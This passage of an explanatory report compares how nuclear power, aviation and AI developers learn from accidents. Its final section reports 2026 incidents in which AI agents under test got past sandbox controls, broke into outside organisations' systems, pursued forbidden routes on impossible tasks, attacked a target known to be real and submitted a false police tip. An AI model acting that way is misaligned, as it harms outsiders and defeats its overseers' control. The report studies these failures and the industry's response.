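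France depended far more on nuclear power than Germany did and had no comparable plan to give it up. Dependence influenced countries' responses, as it had after Chernobyl, but does not fully explain them. China had the lowest nuclear share in the table, yet it resumed building reactors. Its government wanted much more electricity and did not face an election. The United States had a similar share to Germany's, but it had no phase-out law to revive and left most of its response to a regulator whose job was to make plants safe enough to run.

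By relinquishing nuclear power, Germany removed the risk of a meltdown in the reactors it closed, but it also burned more coal than it would have if it had closed coal plants first. Air pollution from coal kills people every year, even without an accident.

### The failed amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Governments' collective response was much weaker than after Chernobyl. In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted a voluntary action plan. In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty that followed Chernobyl. The amendment would have required countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply this aim when choosing safety improvements for existing plants.

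European countries largely supported the proposal, but the United States and Russia opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would take years and that the amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it, leaving members with different duties. The clause on existing plants was also a problem for the United States, which had about a hundred ageing reactors and a rule that generally requires regulators to weigh the benefits of an upgrade against its cost. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, the members could not agree on an amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

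The declaration contains much of the Swiss idea. New plants should meet the stricter aim, while older plants should be assessed regularly for safety and given "reasonably practicable" improvements. But the declaration is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties. The IAEA's detailed standards don't create such duties either, because member states are not obliged to adopt them, as the Japanese government's investigators noted in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion*.

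After Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to notify their neighbours of accidents, which cost little, but the Swiss amendment could have been expensive for the countries with the most old plants. Governments abroad also had less reason to demand a treaty after Fukushima, because little of its fallout reached other countries in harmful amounts. In 2014 the European Union adopted a similar aim in a directive binding on its own members. It already had institutions that could pass such a law, and most of its members with reactors had just paid for the stress tests.

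### Restarts and reversals

By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, and in September that year the government adopted a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. A new government soon dropped the goal. Parliament had meanwhile replaced NISA with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose 2013 standards also apply to existing reactors and require plants to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis before they can restart.

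The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant, first for company since Fukushima* (2026) reports that 33 reactors remain operable, down from 54 before the accident, and that 15 of the 33 have restarted. Besides the wrecked plant and its neighbour, owners gave up several small, old reactors because upgrading them to the new standards would have cost too much, although no politician had ordered them to do so.

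The fifteenth restart, in January 2026, was at TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest in the world. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay; TEPCO Plans to Begin Commercial Operation* (2026) describes a seawall 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. According to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*, TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) on safety at the plant. The years of closure gave TEPCO time to install better equipment but also left it with fewer experienced operators. CNA also reports that half the staff of the restarted reactor had never worked at an operating plant.

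The Japanese government's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim of minimising dependence on nuclear power, and in July 2026 the government announced that it wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

Other countries have also moved back toward nuclear power, mainly because of climate targets, growing demand for electricity and high gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. South Korea abandoned its phase-out in 2022. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the Swiss government proposed allowing new reactors, which voters had banned in 2017. Germany has not reopened any plants. Its utilities have been dismantling them, so a new government could not restore nuclear power nearly as easily as in Japan, where the owners kept many idle reactors in working order.

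### Whether the safety changes lasted

The new equipment has generally lasted longer than the decisions to give up nuclear power. A government can repeal a phase-out with one vote, but it has little reason to remove a seawall that a utility has already paid for. Safety rules have proved less durable than the equipment. In 2019 the American regulator made the FLEX requirements permanent, but its commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect the FLEX equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes. After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension, but a 2023 law lets owners exclude years spent shut down for safety reviews.

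The Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, is a more worrying example. Within weeks of the accident, the plant's owner, the Chubu Electric Power Company, began work on an 18-metre seawall. Experts told Acton and Hibbs that the company chose the height because of political pressure, without a scientific estimate of the largest tsunami that could hit the site. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu had falsified data on the earthquakes Hamaoka might face. The new regulator suspended its safety review of the plant and in July announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence. In September Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned.

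Chubu learned from Fukushima that it needed a sea wall, but it still did not report a hazard honestly when the answer might keep its reactors closed. TEPCO had faced the same temptation with its tsunami estimates. This time the regulator acted differently and Hamaoka stayed shut, so the regulator's independence was probably the most important change here.

### How the state rescued TEPCO

Japanese utilities have unlimited liability for nuclear accidents. Acton and Hibbs report that the utilities apparently asked for this to show local people how confident they were. This liability should have made TEPCO's elimination almost certain, since the government's estimate of the accident's total cost later reached 23.4 trillion yen, far more than the company could pay.

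The government kept TEPCO in business because it needed the company to supply Tokyo with electricity, compensate the victims and clean up the plant. It created a fund in 2011 to finance compensation, and in July 2012 it put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO in exchange for just over half the voting rights. TEPCO has to repay the compensation money over decades, with contributions from the other nuclear utilities. Because those utilities are helping to pay for an accident they did not cause, they have a direct financial reason to care how carefully their competitors operate.

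Several senior managers lost their jobs, but none went to prison. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced three former executives to stand trial. The courts acquitted all three, and the Supreme Court upheld the last of these acquittals in 2025.

TEPCO survived the accident, but its return to nuclear power was not guaranteed. In 2021 the new regulator barred it from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of serious security failures, and did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reports that the company has made restarting the plant a priority to reduce its fuel costs while it pays for Fukushima. The state is TEPCO's largest shareholder, so it also has a financial interest in keeping the company's reactors running.

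## Aviation crashes and the routine sharing of their causes

Airlines have had hundreds of fatal crashes to learn from, while reactor operators have had only a few disasters. Governments agreed in the 1940s to investigate crashes and share the results, and they have since found ways to make airlines act on the findings. An airline is therefore less free to ignore a crash abroad than TEPCO was to ignore the flood at Blayais.

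### From one crash to every fleet

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for the treaty, added detailed rules in 1951 as Annex 13. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative to the investigation, with advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

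The investigators should also be independent of the regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. The NTSB can publicly criticise the FAA but can only recommend changes.

When a regulator finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect or repair the aircraft by a deadline to keep flying it. The regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed sends this information to every country where that type is registered, and most of them adopt it. One decision can change a whole fleet worldwide, and no airline has to be persuaded that a crash is relevant to it. Changes to training and procedures spread more slowly because each country has to put them into its own rules.

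The system doesn't always work as written. Investigators have published final reports on little more than half of recent accidents, according to the airlines' trade association. Investigations also start with a crash, so the industry needed a separate way to learn from near misses.

### The Comet and metal fatigue

In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Within two years, three Comets had broken up in the air, killing 99 people. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* recounts that an Indian inquiry blamed the first break-up, near Calcutta, on a thunderstorm. After the second, off the Italian island of Elba in January 1954, the airline stopped flying its Comets and de Havilland modified everything its engineers thought could have caused the crash. They considered fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Comets returned to service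 on 23 March, and another broke up near Naples on 8 April.

Metal fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads, none of which would break the metal by itself. Pressurising an airliner's cabin puts such a load on it every flight. To test for fatigue, British government scientists put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin split after another 1,830 simulated ones. The crack began at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Searchers off Elba then recovered a piece of the cabin roof with fatigue damage at a similar corner.

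De Havilland had run a fatigue test in 1953, and the cabin had lasted 16,000 cycles, beyond its intended life of 10,000. But engineers had previously pressurised that cabin to twice the normal level, although the rules required only 1.33 times. The extra pressure had permanently altered the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that airlines flew had never had this treatment, so the test overestimated how long their cabins would last. The Comet lost off Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights.

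British investigators explained all this at a public inquiry, "without excuse or coverup", according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations. A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to test a complete cabin for fatigue, using one they had not already used for strength tests. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would insist on similar tests for foreign airliners, the minister called that a different question. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that de Havilland published what it had learned in its company magazine and discussed it with organisations abroad.

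Boeing and other manufacturers designed their jets to be "fail-safe", so that if one part cracked, others could carry its load. De Havilland had relied on retiring or repairing parts after a set number of flights. Boeing cannot have taken the basic fail-safe approach from the British inquiry into the Comet crashes, because it flew the prototype of its 707 in July 1954, before the inquiry opened. The crashes probably did more to make regulators and customers demand fail-safe designs than to give manufacturers the idea.

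Fail-safe design was also insufficient. FAA (2011) lists the loss of two supposedly fail-safe aircraft in 1976 and 1977, one of them a 707. Regulators then required manufacturers to work out how fast cracks would grow and to schedule inspections that would find them in time. Even so, an ageing Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988.

De Havilland's rivals gained more from its accidents than it did. A redesigned Comet flew the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed 22 days later. De Havilland built 77 of the redesigned Comets, while Boeing built about a thousand 707s and closely related aircraft. The Comet's four years on the ground were only part of the reason, since the 707 was also bigger and could fly farther. In 1960 de Havilland became part of Hawker Siddeley, another British manufacturer.

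### TWA 514 and the near miss at Dulles

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The controller cleared it for an approach while it was 44 nautical miles away. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the height shown on the side view of his chart, which was safe only close to the airport. The overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area the aircraft was crossing. The captain noticed this during the descent but decided that the clearance overrode it. The controller assumed that the pilots were responsible for avoiding the ground. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather, a Virginia hill, and all 92 people on board died.

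A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and had landed safely. The crew reported it through a programme, less than a year old, that let United's pilots report hazards to the company anonymously. United warned its own pilots and also contacted the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower, according to the NTSB's accident report, which FAA (2022) has republished, although people often say that it warned only its pilots. United decided that it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA, and nobody told the other airlines.

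TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over approach clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA issued an internal notice to controllers that December and cancelled it six months later. The US Air Force had been raising the same problem since 1967. Even so, FAA witnesses testified after the crash that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB did not accept this testimony, and listed the FAA's slowness among the contributing causes.

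The FAA then required controllers to state a minimum height when they clear aircraft for this kind of approach. According to FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the most important change was an order to fit every airliner with a ground-proximity warning system by December 1975. The system measures how fast the ground is approaching and sounds a warning to climb. Flight 514 had only a simpler alarm, which first sounded seven seconds before impact. Some airlines already had the newer system, and the crash led the FAA to make it compulsory.

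### Confidential reporting

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers had kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA announced a programme that would accept reports without penalising the people who made them. But the FAA also fined pilots and suspended their licences, so they had reason to distrust the offer. The FAA therefore paid NASA to collect and analyse the reports.

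The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) counts more than 338,000 reports in the first twenty years, with no breach of confidentiality, and more than 2,500 alerts about specific hazards, such as a confusing taxiway sign at an airport in Louisiana.

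INPO keeps its plant evaluations from the public, whereas NASA publishes the hazard and withholds only the identity of the person who reported it. Pilots can therefore learn about hazards that people in other organisations encountered. Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* describes the many similar systems that airlines, manufacturers and governments have since set up.

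Voluntary reports cannshow how common a problem is, because most people who encounter it never report it. Collecting data also does not guarantee that anybody will use it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records and found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the same airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had not acted on this pattern.

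Just over a year later, a United Airlines flight came within a few hundred feet of another military helicopter in southern California, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The pilots levelled off after an alarm in the airliner signalled them to change course. Regulators had made the alarm compulsory after earlier mid-air collisions, and it worked, although people had again let the two aircraft get too close.

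### Tenerife, Portland and crew training

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one KLM and one Pan Am, collided in fog on a runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands. The collision killed 583 people, still the most in any aviation accident. The KLM captain, one of his airline's most senior instructors, had begun his take-off without permission. His co-pilot told the tower that they were "at take-off", which the controller took to mean that they were waiting. When the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway, the captain dismissed the question and nobody pressed it.

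After the TWA crash, the NTSB had asked for a shared vocabulary for American pilots and controllers. ICAO's rules now restrict the words "take-off" to giving or cancelling permission to take off, and crews use "departure" at other times. This change took little effort and applied to every airline, but it was harder to get junior officers to contradict senior captains.

After another crash, it was difficult to blame the problem on one airline. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain worked on a landing-gear fault. His colleagues mentioned that fuel was running low, but too mildly to make him land. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board. An obvious precursor was a 1972 crash near Miami, in which an Eastern Air Lines crew became so absorbed in a landing-gear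 light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending, and 101 people died.

Accidents at KLM and United, which both still operate, did the most to bring about the training now known as crew resource management. In 1979 the NTSB recommended teaching captains to listen and other crew members to speak up. NASA held a workshop on the subject for airlines the same year, and in 1981 United began a course that many others copied. American and international rules made the training compulsory for major airlines in the 1990s.

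It is harder to say how many crashes the training has prevented. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its normal controls over Iowa. The crew used the engines to steer it to an airport, with help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain gave the training much of the credit. Instructors can also observe in a simulator whether co-pilots speak up more readily. But crashes are too rare for a single airline to show that the training reduced its crash rate.

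### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Software known as MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to competition with Airbus. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and let airlines avoid expensive simulator training. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Its engineers later gave the software more power over the aircraft while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who objected.

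The investigation produced useful information quickly. A week after the crash, Boeing warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond. The directive did not mention the MCAS software, which Boeing had also left out of the pilots' manual. Boeing told airlines about it three days later. By the end of November, Indonesian investigators had published a preliminary report describing the repeated nose-down commands and revealing that the same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. The crew on that flight had switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely, but they did not record this step in the log.

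In early December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The aircraft kept flying because the FAA thought the directive would reduce this risk enough while Boeing rewrote the software. The directive relied on pilots recognising the fault within seconds, amid several misleading alarms. Boeing had made a similar assumption during development, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The foreign regulators and airlines deciding whether to keep flying the MAX did not have the FAA's estimate, which a congressional committee published a year later.

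Some people in the industry also distanced themselves from the crash by pointing to Lion Air's maintenance and pilot training. The airline did have a poor safety record, and its mechanics had fitted a miscalibrated sensor, but a single bad sensor could set off MCAS at any airline.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had the directive's instructions and switched off the electric motor, but apparently could not turn the manual wheel at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. At a rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another within 132 days of the first would have been about 11%, and the fleet was still a small fraction of its planned size. So the FAA's estimate was probably too low, even as a forecast of what would happen if nobody did anything.

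| Date in March 2019 | Decisions on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground it; the FAA says it is still airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and India stop flights; the FAA says it has no basis for doing so |
| 13 | Canada grounds it, followed a few hours later by the United States |

Regulators normally follow the regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed, but the FAA was almost the last to ground the MAX. China had the largest MAX fleet and was in a trade dispute with the United States, so safety may not have been its only motive. The other regulators that acted early had less obvious reasons to embarrass Boeing. They acted because two crashes of a new aircraft looked alike, whereas the FAA waited for satellite data showing that the flight paths had been similar.

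The FAA let the MAX, which Boeing still sells, fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and to act only once each time it detects a problem, and pilots now had to do simulator training. Several foreign regulators made their own assessments before allowing the aircraft to fly, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

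### The fall in passengers' risk of death

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT divided passenger deaths on commercial flights by the number of boardings. Their figures, reported in MIT News' *Study*, include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
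| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 over the whole period, roughly halving every decade. Fortune (2025) notes that the annual rate of improvement did not slow, even though each further reduction should be harder to achieve.

Deaths vary a great deal from year to year. ICAO counted 72 on scheduled flights in 2023, about one per 59 million passengers, and 296 in 2024, about one per 15 million. One crash in South Korea accounted for 179 of the 2024 deaths. In 2025 the Washington collision and an Air India crash at Ahmedabad together killed 327 people, including some on the ground. The year 2023 was unusually good, and the higher numbers since then do not show that the long decline has ended.

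### How much of this came from learning

Barnett mentions better technology, extensive training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB as likely causes, but he and Reig Torra did not measure their separate effects. Nobody can separate these effects neatly, because airlines adopted some of the technology and training in response to crashes. For example, the FAA credits the original ground-proximity warning system and its successor with reducing the rate at which airliners under control hit the ground from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. An engineer invented the original system, and the TWA crash led American airlines to buy it. The successor, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, reached the market in 1997 and owed much to satellite navigation.

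Other improvements would have happened even if there had been far fewer accidents. Airlines wanted reliable engines because breakdowns are expensive, and they bought simulators partly because training in a real aircraft costs more. Better weather forecasts and navigation also reduced delays. The switch from piston engines to jets explains less of the fall in deaths than one might expect, since most large airlines had already made it by 1968. Part of the fall in Barnett and Reig Torra's figures comes from airport security, because they include deaths from bombings and hijackings.

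Comparing countries gives a better idea of how much equipment matters. Barnett and Reig Torra divided the world into three tiers by safety record. The top tier includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the middle tier includes India and Brazil. In both tiers, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight in 2018–22 was about one in 80 million. In the remaining countries the risk was 36.5 times that in the top tier, even though their airlines buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and can read the same accident reports.

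Some of those airlines fly older aircraft into more difficult airports, so worse training, maintenance and regulation don't explain the whole gap. But aircraft alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. Risk in the bottom tier also roughly halved in the latest period, which is consistent with either the spread of newer aircraft or the adoption of lessons from elsewhere. If those countries had matched the top tier, they would have avoided about 97% of their passenger deaths.

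## The AI test incidents of 2026 and what other developers did

Aviation has a treaty on crash investigations and regulators that can ground a fleet. AI developers had almost nothing comparable in the summer of 2026, when they discovered that their models had reached other organisations' computer systems during tests. As a result, they at first learned from one another mostly voluntarily.

The tests mostly involved AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can break into computers to learn which safeguards the released version needs. They switch off some safeguards for these tests and usually confine the agents to a sandbox, an environment that should have no connection to outside systems. In several tests, agents left their intended environment and reached real systems. There are no reports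 of injuries.

### OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken in during an internal test, and called the incident unprecedented. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had its first security alert on 19 July and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

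OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent communicating in ways it should not have, and several cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what these signs meant. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. The warning failed to get from one part of the company to another, much as the Davis-Besse warning failed to get from one company to another before the accident at Three Mile Island.

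Moody (2026) adds in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki in the spring. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public in September.

Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives quickly pressed OpenAI for details and that the company promised to publish a technical report "for everyone". The report came out on 26 August, and any developer could use its finding that agents looked for other ways when they could not succeed by permitted means. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

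OpenAI also gave two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents reasoned and did. Redwood Research called this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026). But OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and its own response to the incident was outside the scope. METR and Redwood Research therefore could not examine why nobody had acted on the signs in May.

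### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models, responded within two days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began reviewing its own tests "in response to this incident". It started the review on 23 July, found signs of trouble and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which different Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems.

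Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six of them were involved in the incidents. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble contacting one. The two it reached had noticed nothing. On 30 July it published its findings and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

This is the clearest case of learning from others in the 2026 incidents, because Anthropic said another company's accident prompted it to look. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the three breaches might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

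Anthropic stressed the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had defeated the controls on their sandbox, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's instructions had also told the models that they had no internet access, so the models could mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour.

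These differences were real, but Anthropic had relied on them too heavily. On 9 September it withdrew part of its explanation. It had taken the models' written reasoning as good evidence of what they believed, and now thought its claims had been too strong. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

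The first review had also missed an incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while collecting material for METR's outside inquiry, before METR had begun its work. The set contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

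METR's agreement with Anthropic covers more than its agreement with OpenAI did. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It also gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### When the incidents happened and came to light

Most of these incidents happened before OpenAI's warning on 21 July, so they cannot show that developers failed to learn from it. Developers seemed to have ignored the warning because news of the incidents kept coming out for months. The dates below come mainly from the companies and from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

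| Developer or tester | Happened in 2026 | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Date unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian health statistics site | 18 June | Date unclear | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face before 16 July, by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
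| Meta | Date unclear | Date unclear | 5 August |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Date unclear | By 25 September |
| Trajectory Labs | 20, 23 and 26 October | From 20 October | By 16 November |

The table leaves out some less serious events. On 18 July, for instance, a small Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in late September. That number is a poor measure of the danger, since it includes both serious and trivial cases and grows as companies search harder.

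### One testing company, several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents, and the cases at Meta and Google, occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity skills for several developers. According to Noqta, on 29 July Irregular also reported an incident involving an OpenAI model, separate from the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes the incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than independent failures.

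A supplier shared by several companies can spread a fault among them, but it can also warn them about it. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's incident involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The Meta incident therefore probably predates Anthropic's warning to Irregular on 27 July. Irregular acted more openly than Babcock & Wilcox had before Three Mile Island. Hexnode reports that Irregular paused its evaluations after the OpenAI case and notified the outsiders affected. *Addressing Recent Incidents* presents Irregular's review as part of a wider industry effort to keep tests contained.

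Google handled its case differently, disclosing only after The Wall Street Journal asked in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites in May. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model had confused real sites with test targets and stopped each time. Google called this mistaken identity rather than "misalignment", which means a model pursuing something its developers did not intend.

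Anthropic had a similar view of its own incidents in July but published them anyway. Irregular's other customers needed to know that agents in its tests could reach the internet, whether or not Gemini was misaligned. If Google knew by June, a public warning then might have led Anthropic to find its breaches weeks earlier.

The incidents did not all have the same cause, and ComplexDiscovery warns against treating them as repeats of the same escape. Checking for open connections, as Anthropic needed to do, would not have prevented what happened at OpenAI.

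### Incidents after the warning

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a cybersecurity test in which the AI agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the institute's count of 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs. As far as AISI knows, none of the attempts succeeded.

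AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so OpenAI's lesson about weak sandboxes applied less directly than the broader lesson that an agent might attack outsiders to finish a task. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests two days before AISI's began. But four days was very little time for another organisation to redesign a test, so this seems at most a weak example of failing to learn.

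A joint review by AISI and Anthropic, published on 23 October, suggested that better instructions alone would not have fixed the problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

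OpenAI's incident of 20 September is stronger evidence. After OpenAI had spent two months adding safeguards, an agent in a training run still got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI had failed to learn enough from its own accident, rather than from someone else's. It did stop the affected run quickly, which was an improvement on July, when its agents had been active at Hugging Face for days before it realised.

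Trajectory Labs, a research company, ran its tests three months after OpenAI's disclosure. It wanted to know what agents would do with an impossible task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how the company asked them to obtain answers to non-existent problems in a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory repeatedly told the agents never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them tried to find a way into Epoch's website. Epoch noticed, and Trajectory discovered what had happened from its transcripts and informed Epoch the next morning.

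The two organisations then moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing the agents would have internet access. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that no private data was accessed. Trajectory identified the agents as versions of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not independently confirm this.

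By October both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly warned that impossible tasks encourage agents to exceed their limits. Trajectory had evidently taken some notice of the warning, since it chose to study this behaviour, but it still exposed an outside organisation's live website to it, at first without consent. It later admitted that its procedures had been inadequate. According to Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* dates the first press report, by BleepingComputer, to 16 November.

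### Who paused, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training as well as testing. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Both companies found that faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat.

| Organisation | What it paused | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
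| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it had added safeguards |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
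| Irregular | The evaluations involved in the OpenAI case | Unclear |
| Trajectory Labs | All safety tests | From 2 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's summer pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI might have slowed down because of Astra even without the incident. In September it also delayed the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

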